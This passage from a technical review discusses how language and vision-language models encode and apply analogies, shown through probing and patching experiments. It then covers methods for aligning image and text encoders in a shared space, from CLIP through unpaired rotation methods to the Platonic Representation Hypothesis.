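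### Blocking attention and reading activations

To find out which parts of the prompt an answer depends on, Lee and colleagues stopped the last token, "to", from attending to one earlier position at a time, over a window of a fifth of the model's layers. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, probably because the activation at "Jane Austen" already contained the relevant information about the novel. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers clearly lowered accuracy. When the model's original answer was wrong, blocking the linking word "as" often changed that answer, mostly in the early and middle layers. The linking word therefore influenced these failures, either because it held the wrong information or because it did not pass on the right information.

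The researchers then read the activations using Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt that leads the model to describe it. To look for the relation, they used a prompt that gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "*Persuasion* is to" and the activation copied from "Jane Austen". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as encoded. To look for facts about Austen, they had the model write a short description and checked whether it mentioned names from Wikipedia passages about her.

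The model represented facts about the entities whether its answer was right or wrong, but it represented the relation much less often when the answer was wrong. In many failures, then, the model had represented Jane Austen as a person but not as the author of the book just mentioned. The model could recall that fact when asked directly, so it had the relation "author of", but the example had failed to activate it.

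One weakness of the method is that the second prompt names *Persuasion*, so the model might have inferred the relation there, from the title and an activation recognisable as Austen's. This would probably raise the count for both right and wrong answers, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

### Two repairs

Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers, using three relations: "author of", "composer of" and "official language of". They first replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy the model had solved. For example, "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen" might become "*The Sign of Four* is to Arthur Conan Doyle". This should help if the model had failed to extract the relation from the original pair, since it had already extracted it from the new one.

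For the analogies that were still wrong, they patched the activation at the second entity into the position of "as". They tried every combination of source and destination layer and reported the best one. Patching worked mainly when the activation came from the first half of the network and went into an early layer at "as", so that it still passed through most of the network.

| Share of wrong answers corrected | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
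|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By patching, of those still wrong | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models often have as much trouble applying the relation as encoding it. They contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to extract the relation and find it comparatively easy to apply. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's participants could use the fortress story once they had the hint.

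The percentages may overstate what each repair did. A model that is nearly tied between two answers might switch after any change to the prompt, and the researchers did not report how often an arbitrary new pair had the same effect. Choosing the best layers on the same analogies used to test the patch also favours it. A successful patch doesn't prove that the relation was already fully encoded, since a second copy of Austen's activation gives the model another chance to extract it.

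For word analogies, the evidence for encoding failures is stronger than the evidence for application failures, because the activation readings and the first repair agree. The evidence for application failures comes mostly from the patch. Such failures are still plausible, because the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently are mostly not the ones that produce the answer. Neither repair corrected the remaining 38% to 50% of the errors.

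### Aligning two stories

A story analogy has many parts to match, so Lee and colleagues measured how well a model's activations pair the parts of one story with those of the other. They used the 360 problems of StoryAnalogy-MCQ and kept only two answers for each, the right one and the wrong one that shared the most nouns with the original story. Each model saw every problem twice, with the answers in both orders, and had to be right both times, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B solved 42%, 55% and 61% of the problems, respectively.

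Their measure, the Mutual Alignment Score, compares the activation of every token in one story with that of every token in the other, at one layer. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's closest counterpart by cosine similarity. For stories of $m$ and $n$ tokens,

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}.$$

Suppose one text describes water flowing through pipes into a house, and the other air flowing through the windpipe into the lungs. With these invented similarities, the score is 2/3:

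| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| pipes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| house | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, as are "house" and "lungs". The closest word to "pipes" is "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "pipes" has no match. Unlike the Dirichlet energy that Minegishi and colleagues used for invented domains, this score can be computed without knowing the counterparts in advance.

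When a model solved a problem, its activations aligned the original story more closely with the right answer than with the wrong one, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it failed, the wrong answer was better aligned in most layers. The researchers did not test whether changing the alignment changed the answer, so the alignment could be a cause of success or a by-product of it. The alignment score also matches tokens one at a time and does not measure whether the events in the two stories have the same causes.

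A probe trained on the activation at the end of a pair of stories gave a similar result. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen, it distinguished analogous pairs from misleadingly similar ones 82.9% of the time on average. However, the misleading stories were chosen because they shared nouns with the original, so a probe could do well by detecting shared nouns.

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on 18 story problems, each with a true and a false analogy. In BERT, an early language model from Google, the representation of the original story was closer to that of the true analogy than to that of the false one 78% of the time, not far below people's accuracy of 84.7%. But the representations of the true and false analogies were very similar to each other, and the problems BERT got right bore no relation to those people found easy. A score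 near human level can therefore come from small differences that may have little to do with the analogy.

### What probes find and models do not report

If models often encode an analogy but fail to use it, a probe should do better than the model's own answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of parallel. The narrative parallels came from the 872 most fluent stories in ARN, the benchmark of stories based on proverbs. The rhetorical parallels came from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases with matching structure, such as "satiety might thirst" and "life might die".

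In both tasks the solver ranks a list of candidates by how well they parallel a given story or phrase. The researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision. For each true match, they calculated the share of candidates up to and including it that were true matches, then averaged these shares. A list with its two true matches in first and fourth place scores (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, and a list with all its true matches at the top scores 1.

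| | Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative parallels | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Rhetorical parallels | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the small one when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the open models encode rhetorical structure but cannot use it when prompted, and that they encode narrative analogies only weakly.

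The first conclusion is doubtful. A program given only the distance between two phrases in a sermon scored 0.98, better than the probe, because parallel phrases usually stand next to each other. Activations can carry information about position and neighbouring text, so the probe may have been detecting closeness. The prompted models saw the candidates in random order, which removed that clue. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that distance dominates the rhetorical task, but they still interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as evidence of information the model encodes but doesn't use.

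The similar results from probing and prompting on the narrative task also need careful interpretation. Given a true and a false match for a story, the prompted Llama models scored the true one higher 49% and 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. If the probes had to rank similar lists, their score of 0.35 means they found almost nothing either. Training a probe added little, since comparing the activations by cosine similarity scored 0.32.

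For stories, the evidence from small models suggests that they fail to encode the analogy. This agrees with the finding by Khojasteh and colleagues that short abstract labels for events made far analogies easier to find. But the larger models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 must represent much of what the task requires, because they ranked the stories far better than a probe on the small Llama model could. Outside researchers cannot check how they do so, because their developers do not publish the weights.

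### Matching pictures by object or by relation

Pictures allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can make resemblance and relation favor different answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built the invented domains, adapts a task from developmental psychology for vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The model sees two pictures with the same made-up name, such as "XXX", and has to say which of two further pictures is also an XXX.

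In one trial, both examples show three shapes in the order small, large, small. One candidate repeats this pattern with green squares, which appear in neither example. The other reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the examples but breaks the pattern. A model that links the name to the relation chooses the green squares, and one that links it to the objects chooses the familiar shapes. Neither choice is strictly wrong, but young children start out closer to the object match and come to prefer the relation as they grow up.

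The researchers used 729 trials, each with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50%. The table shows the share of relational choices when the models answered immediately and when they first reasoned step by step in writing.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
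| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 50% | 50% |
| InternVL3 8B | 29% | 52% |
| InternVL3 38B | 100% | 99% |

Larger models in a family generally chose the relational match more often. Putting more objects in each picture also helped, presumably because the pattern stood out more. Gemma 4 E4B chose the relational match 53% of the time with two objects and 80% with twenty. Small random changes to the colours and sizes made that choice less frequent, even when a red shape was still recognisably red. The perfect scores partly reflect easy patterns. When the examples shared only the number of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 93%.

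### Layers and heads behind each match

Minegishi and colleagues used a version of representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find where relational and object matches arise in the models. At every layer, they compared the activations for the four pictures with two target patterns: a relational pattern, with the relational candidate close to both examples, and an object pattern, with the object candidate close to both. In Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B, the object pattern fit better in the early layers. The relational pattern fit better from about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. In the 0.8B model, the object pattern fit better at every layer.

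The target patterns for the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, so a layer cannot score above 0.5 on both, and a rise in one score tends to come with a fall in the other. Some of the apparent competition therefore comes from the measure itself. The 0.8B model could still have a direction for the relation that contributes too little to the overall similarity to show up in the scores.

The researchers next looked for the attention heads responsible. They ran Gemma 4 26B twice, with the relational match as image A and then as image B. They patched one head's output at the last position from the second run into the first and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards B. Most heads had almost no effect. The strongest head supporting the relational match was head 12 in layer 28, close to the end of the network, and the strongest supporting the object match was head 11 in layer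 12. In five other models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

A head that only carried the letter of the chosen answer would pass the same test, because the letter changes between the two runs. This is a real possibility for a head so close to the output. In one check that involves no letters, the researchers switched off the three strongest relational heads while Gemma solved puzzles from ARC, and accuracy fell further than when they switched off three random heads. So the heads matter beyond the original task, but three random heads are a weak comparison because most heads have little effect on any single output.

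In a test of 60 judgements, switching off the same three heads reduced the share of relational matches Gemma 4 26B chose from 100% to 50% when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step without those heads, it still chose the relational match every time.

This result separates encoding from application less clearly than the word analogies do. Qwen 3.5 0.8B scored 50% with or without written reasoning, and none of its layers grouped the pictures by relation, which suggests that it failed to encode the relation. Gemma 4 E2B and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose the object match when they answered directly but the relational match after writing out their reasoning, so they could find and use the relation. They may have failed when answering directly because they encoded the relation too weakly to outweigh the resemblance between objects, or because they worked it out only while writing.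 Minegishi and colleagues did not trace how step-by-step reasoning reaches the relational answer without the heads they identified.

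## Placing images and text in one space

Vision-language models can compare a picture with a sentence because they turn both into vectors in one space, called a shared latent space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to a sentence about dogs. Networks trained separately on pictures and on text each develop their own coordinates, so their vectors cannot be compared directly. An image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, might put photographs of dogs near (0.9, 0.1), while a text encoder puts sentences about dogs near (−0.3, 0.8). Researchers have built shared spaces from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, from a few hundred, and more recently without any captioned pictures.

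### Training both encoders together

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that learned together from 400 million pictures with captions. Its training method, contrastive learning, pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from other captions. Every training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector for picture $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for caption $j$, both of length one, so that $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity. The loss is

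$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption from the batch for picture $i$, and the second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities, and CLIP adjusts it during training.

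Take three pairs, a temperature of 0.1 and these invented similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Picture of a cat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Picture of a truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The model matches the dog picture to the right caption with a probability of 71% and the truck picture with 91%, but the cat picture with only 26%, because that picture is closer to "a dog" than to "a cat". In the other direction, it matches the captions to the right pictures with probabilities of 49%, 47% and 91%. The loss is 0.56. If a training step raises the similarity between the cat picture and "a cat" to 0.4 and lowers its similarity to "a dog" to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.15.

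The batch determines how much detail the encoders have to capture. If it contains one dog, a vector that encodes only "dog" is enough to find the right caption. If it contains a wet poodle and a sleeping terrier, the vectors have to encode the breed or the activity as well.

### The modality gap

Even after this training, CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues described this separation as the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). The form of the loss explains how it can persist. Start with a model that has no gap. Give every picture vector an extra coordinate $g$ and every caption vector an extra coordinate $-g$, then shrink the other coordinates so that all the vectors still have length one. The similarity between a picture and a caption becomes

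$$s' = (1 - g^2)\,s - g^2.$$

Subtracting the same amount from every similarity does not change the probabilities, and a lower temperature compensates for the shrinking, so the loss is exactly the same with or without the gap. With $g = 0.6$, a similarity of 0.9 between a picture and its caption drops to 0.22, while a similarity of 0 between two unrelated pictures rises to 0.36. A photograph of a dog would then be closer to a photograph of a truck than to the words "a dog".

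CLIP can still rank captions well, because a ranking only compares captions with other captions. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP as a reference in a search through 5,000 pictures. The average similarity between a caption and its own picture was only 0.30, but the right picture was among the 16 closest for 75% of the captions. The gap causes trouble in searches of mixed pictures and texts, because the closest items tend to be the same kind as the query. Subtracting the average picture vector from every picture vector, and the average caption vector from every caption vector, removes a constant offset like $g$.

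The loss also does not require the two encoders to organise images and text in the same way. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared each picture's ten closest pictures with its caption's ten closest captions and measured how many matched. On two sets of carefully captioned photographs, some pairs of separately trained image and text models agreed on more than 30% of these neighbours, more than CLIP's two encoders did. Agreement was higher still in Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer jointly trained model from Alibaba. So joint training can produce this agreement, but placing matching items close together does not guarantee it.

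### Fitting a map between finished encoders

If two separately trained encoders already arrange their material similarly, a simple map between them may replace joint training. The map needs far fewer pairs because the encoders stay frozen (their weights do not change). *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Merullo and colleagues connected frozen image encoders to language models with one learned linear transformation, whose output the language model receives in place of word embeddings.

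A linear map can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it. Fitting one directly means finding the matrix $A$ that minimizes $\|XA - Y\|^2$, where the rows of $X$ are picture vectors and the rows of $Y$ are the matching caption vectors. For vectors of 768 numbers, $A$ has almost 590,000 entries, so a few hundred picture-caption pairs leave most of it undetermined.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, which keep all distances the same. The best one has a closed formula. Decompose $X^\top Y$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition, and take

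$$W = U V^\top.$$

In this invented example with two dimensions, the dog and the car are the known pairs, and the horse tests the result.

| | Picture vector | Caption vector | Picture vector after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0.4, 1.0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Horse | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.16, 0.88) |

The known pairs give

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.0 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

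which is a rotation of 53 degrees. It misses both known captions slightly, but it puts the horse 0.06 from its caption, closer than to any other. The unrestricted linear map would hit the dog and the car exactly and put the horse at (0.08, 1.12), 0.22 from its caption. It has enough freedom to fit the accidents of two pairs.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, fitted such rotations to 41,391 pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. They tested 21 combinations of seven image encoder versions and three text encoders. Their main measure is the share of captions that rank above a picture's true caption, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The rotations averaged 0.0036, which is close to 0 but still leaves around 146 wrong captions ahead of the right one among about 40,000 candidates. Koepke and colleagues also mention a 2026 result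 in which a rotation connects separately trained contrastive models to each other.

### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, and Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares its reference items to landmarks on a map. A researcher picks $k$ items, called anchors, that exist in both modalities, such as photographs with captions. Each new item $z$ then gets a list of its similarities to the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, with $E$ as the encoder:

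$$r(z) = \big[\cos(E(z), E(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(E(z), E(a_k))\big].$$

With a dog and a car as anchors, the lists might look like this:

| Item | Similarity to the dog anchor | Similarity to the car anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Photograph of a truck | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Sentence about a horse | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sentence about a truck | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The image encoder computed the first two rows and the text encoder the last two, but the rows are directly comparable. The horse photograph is 0.14 from the horse sentence and 0.78 from the truck sentence. Rotating either encoder's space would leave the table unchanged, because rotation preserves cosines.

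Two anchors are not enough to distinguish a horse from a cow, however, since both are somewhat like a dog and unlike a car. The method needs enough varied anchors to distinguish the items that matter. It also fails where the encoders represent similarity differently. If an image encoder places a horse close to a brown sofa because of the colour, no choice of anchors will make that similarity match the text encoder's.

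### Translating between text encoders without pairs

Jha and colleagues did without pairs, but first for an easier problem, translating between two text encoders. They wanted to know whether someone who stole a database of text vectors could learn about the documents without access to the encoder that produced the vectors. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's. One component converts a vector from the first encoder into a common format, a shared network processes it, and another component converts the result into the second encoder's format.

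The two encoders read entirely different texts during training, so the translator never sees a correct answer. Four requirements take the place of one:

- Translated vectors must look like real ones. A second network learns to tell them apart, and the translator learns to defeat it. The same contest takes place in the common format.
- A vector that goes into the common format and back to its own encoder's space must come out nearly unchanged.
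- A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back must also return nearly unchanged.
- Two vectors must be as similar after translation as they were before.

With only the first requirement, a translator could turn every text about dogs into a realistic vector for a text about cars. The other requirements make such swaps harder. When Jha and colleagues removed the third requirement, the fourth, or the contest in the common format, accuracy for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to zero.

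The test was whether a translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other candidate. Some encoders shared a base model and were so similar that their vectors matched without translation, so the ranges below cover only encoders built on different base models.

| Texts | Candidates | Correct vector closest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
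| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, into CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Questions and answers, out of CLIP's space | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Translation therefore became unreliable when the subject matter was very different from the training texts or when one encoder had learned partly from pictures. It also needed a lot of data. Accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the two encoders instead of a million, but only 1% with 10,000. Training often failed too. Only 3 of 15 runs succeeded for one pair of unrelated encoders, and the researchers reported the best of several attempts for each pair.

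They also used the translator to search for pictures by caption. It had learned only from text, but it could translate caption vectors from a text-only encoder into CLIP's space, which already contained CLIP's picture vectors. The right picture was among the 16 closest out of 5,000 for 23% of the captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3% for guessing. The link between pictures and text came from CLIP's paired training, so this does not show that a translator can find that link itself.

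Dar replaced the network with a nearly pure rotation. His method, mini-vec2vec, sorts each encoder's vectors into about 20 clusters, then pairs the clusters across encoders so that the similarities among one encoder's clusters best match those among the other's. The paired clusters serve as anchors for relative representations, which are used to find a rough match for each text. Procrustes fits a rotation to these matches, and further rounds of matching and fitting improve it. With the same five text encoders, 96% to 100% of the texts ended up closest to their correct counterparts. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. The rotation's success suggests that these text encoders organise sentences in almost the same way and differ mainly in their choice of axes.

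### Matching pictures to words blindly

Pictures and words are harder to match. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged the image vectors for each class, such as cats, and the text vectors for several phrases naming that class. They then looked for the assignment of names to image classes that makes the distances between the image averages agree best with the distances between the text averages.

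Suppose the distances are these:

| | Cat–dog | Cat–aeroplane | Dog–aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between pictures | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Between words | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 under the correct assignment and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 if the names "cat" and "dog" are swapped. The other four assignments all misname the aeroplane and give between 42 and 72, so the aeroplane is easy to identify. Cat and dog are distinguishable only because the cat is a little farther from the aeroplane in both spaces, and a small error in one distance could swap their names.

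As in Gentner's account of analogy, this procedure pairs objects by their relations to each other and ignores everything else about them. But the only relation it uses is distance, whereas an analogy depends on several relations that fit together.

The researchers could find the best assignment for ten classes out of more than 3.6 million possibilities. Across more than 30 image models and 27 language models, most combinations beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, gave the best results, with 80% accuracy on one set of ten everyday classes and 100% on another. Search methods that got stuck on a worse assignment did badly. In one comparison, two of them averaged 34% and 38%, while the best possible assignment was always correct.

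Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. The researchers found some sets of up to about 40 classes that could still be matched well, but they used the correct pairing to pick them, so someone without it would not know which classes to choose. CLIP usually did best on large sets, as expected of a model trained on captions. The search also quickly becomes impractical, because doubling the number of classes multiplies the running time by about 32. Even a perfect search could not tell apart two classes that have the same distances to all the others, or match an idea such as "freedom of speech", which has no typical picture.

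In a further test, the program grouped the pictures into ten clusters without being told which belonged together, then assigned a name to each cluster. The best combination of models labelled 51% of the pictures correctly.

### Matching individual pictures and captions

GeoWarP drops the classes and fits a single rotation between large sets of pictures and captions. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, describe two stages:

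1. Sort the pictures and the captions into 30 clusters each, and pair the clusters whose similarities to each other agree best. Repeat this 30 times with different samples and average the results to get a rough starting map.
2. Use the current map to pair 10,000 pictures with 10,000 captions, one to one. Fit the best rotation to these guessed pairs, and repeat 100 times.

The second stage can improve a roughly correct map because the errors in the guessed pairs partly cancel. But if the first stage pairs the wrong clusters, the guesses reinforce the mistake. In the researchers' tests, the quality of the cluster matching mattered most.

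With pictures and captions from separate halves of COCO, the method ranked an average of 15% of captions above the true one, compared with 22% for mini-vec2vec and 0.06% for CLIP. vec2vec was close to chance. When the captions came from a different dataset, the error rose to 24%, which is still better than chance, so the method does not depend on the two sets containing hidden matching pairs. The coarse alignment it produces usually gets the type of scene and the broad category of object right, but often misses the exact caption.

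How well GeoWarP works depends on how similarly the two encoders arrange their material. Across pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, a standard measure of that similarity explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's results. But computing the measure requires matched pairs, so it can't be used to predict whether the method will work when there are none.

GeoWarP can also use a few known pairs. In tests with DINOv2 and one language model, its error with 20 or fewer pairs was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best of seven other methods, which included linear maps, rotations and a method based on anchors. The other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with none, except one that never matched it. With 1,000 pairs, a plain rotation did nearly as well as GeoWarP. GeoWarP had aligned these two models well without pairs, so its advantage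 is probably smaller with other models.

### Pooling several encoders

Yin and colleagues found GeoWarP unreliable across many combinations. In 68 of its 105 fits, more than 5% of captions ranked above the true one, which they counted as failure. Their own method, ConsensusAlign, uses correspondences that are available even when no one knows which caption belongs to which picture, because all the image encoders can process the same pictures and all the text encoders the same captions.

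The method joins the vectors from all the image encoders end to end and compresses the result to 768 numbers per picture. It does the same for the captions, then uses GeoWarP's procedure to fit one rotation between the two pooled spaces. It connects each encoder to its pool with Procrustes, using the known correspondences. Afterwards, a user needs only one image encoder, one text encoder and one matrix.

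| Method | Pairs used | Captions ranked above the true one | Failed fits | Average accuracy on ten image-classification tests | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0 | 48% | 105 of 105 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| mini-vec2vec | 0 | 23% | 102 of 105 | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| GeoWarP | 0 | 15% | 68 of 105 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0 | 1.0% | 0 of 105 | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Best rotation | 41,391 | 0.4% | 0 of 105 | 24.7% | 36.0% |

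The last column comes from a separate test with 1,000 pictures and 5,000 captions. Without any picture-caption pairs, the pooled method reached about four fifths of the classification accuracy of a rotation fitted to more than 41,000 pairs. It was less successful at finding exact captions. Pooling helps because it averages out the peculiarities of individual encoders. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two spaces arrange their items identically, the pooled spaces scored 0.73, while single pairs of encoders scored between 0.48 and 0.68.

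Pooling did not help on captioned medical images, such as X-rays, or on molecules with written descriptions, where ConsensusAlign and GeoWarP both stayed near chance. Both methods look for the rotation that brings the guessed pairs closest together. On these data, a wrong rotation scored better than the one fitted to true pairs, so a longer search would not have helped.

The method also failed when the researchers fitted it from scratch on two smaller collections of photographs with detailed captions, where more than 10% of captions ranked above the true one. When they kept the rotation learned on COCO and refitted only the encoders' connections to the pools, this fell to 3% and 4%. A link between pictures and text learned on one dataset can therefore carry over to another that is too small to learn it from.

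### Dictionaries shared between models

A rotation aligns whole vectors, but it doesn't show which concepts the two models have in common. A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that Anthropic presented in 2024, is meant to show this. It reads the activations of two networks for the same input and gives each feature a single strength $z_i$, but a separate direction in each network:

$$\hat{h}^A = b^A + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = b^B + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B.$$

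Training minimises the reconstruction error in both networks plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i z_i \big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$. A feature is shared if its direction is long in both networks. If its direction in one network is close to zero, the feature belongs only to the other. For an image encoder and a text encoder, "the same input" has to mean a picture and its caption, so this method also needs paired data.

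The penalty can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to only one network. Suppose a concept is strong in network A but contributes a component of length 0.3 to network B's activation. If the concept's strength is 1 and $\lambda = 0.7$, leaving it out of B adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the error, while including it in full adds 0.21 to the penalty. Training will therefore leave it out of B, and the concept will seem to exist only in A.

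Feature splitting can also lower the share of features common to both networks, even if neither network changes. In a larger dictionary, a single dog feature that is active in both might split into "dog seen from behind", which captions rarely mention, and "dog called Rex", which no picture shows.

Other methods provide some evidence for shared units and directions. Koepke and colleagues cite the "Rosetta neurons" that Dravid and colleagues found in 2023, individual units that respond to similar visual concepts in separately trained image models. Because all of these are image models, the finding doesn't extend to text. Herbst and colleagues compared image and text models after compressing their activations, and found that about 100 dimensions preserved most of the agreement between a picture's neighbours and its caption's neighbours. That is 2% to 7% of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the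 language models' activations. It is not a count of shared concepts, because many concepts can overlap in the same dimensions.

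## Whether separately trained networks converge on one space

Rotations and cluster matching can connect an image encoder to a text encoder only if the two already arrange their representations in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect this similarity. It proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on one representation, a shared statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learned enough from either would recover the same objects.

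### Three arguments for convergence

The first argument for convergence is that networks trained on more data and more tasks have fewer ways to differ. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ears, fur or the background. If it also has to name breeds, judge distances and describe what the animals are doing, fewer representations will work.

Network size also affects convergence. If one representation is best for a training objective, two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while two large networks can both come close to it, and so to each other.

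Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple solutions and that larger networks do so more strongly, which would make a large network less likely to fit its data in a needlessly complicated way of its own.

Each argument describes a pressure toward convergence, but none shows that the pressure is strong enough to produce it. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks did not converge, but Huh and colleagues claim convergence only for systems that have to do many tasks well.

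They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution gives observations $a$ and $b$ the similarity

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}.$$

The fraction is how many times more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance. If a dog lead appears in 2% of all scenes and in 10% of scenes with a dog, the fraction is 5 and its logarithm is 1.6. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, the fraction is the same in both modalities, and so are the similarities that the two networks learn.

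Real captions don't meet this condition. Suppose people describing a dog rarely mention its lead because it is obvious. If the word "lead" appears in 1% of all captions and 2% of captions about dogs, the fraction is 2 and the logarithm only 0.7. Huh and colleagues accept that some information is available in only one modality, such as what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two models will agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information.

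### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

Their main evidence comes from the mutual nearest-neighbour score. A researcher takes $n$ items, such as photographs with captions. For each item $i$, $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items whose photographs are closest to its own in the image model's space, and $N^B_k(i)$ is the matching set for captions in the text model's space. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

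$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

In this invented example, each model places five items along a line, and $k$ is 2.

| Item | Position among pictures | Position among captions | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 3 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
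| Car | 10 | 10 | truck, cat | truck, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Truck | 12 | 12 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. With $k = 1$ it drops to 0.4, because only the car and the truck have the same closest neighbour in both models. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but the image model puts the dog closest to the wolf and the text model puts it closest to the cat. The larger neighbourhood mostly measures agreement about broad groups, while the smaller one also reflects disagreement within them.

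Two unrelated spaces would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.25 for $k = 1$. With $k = 4$, every item's neighbours are all the other items, so the score is 1 whatever the models have learned.

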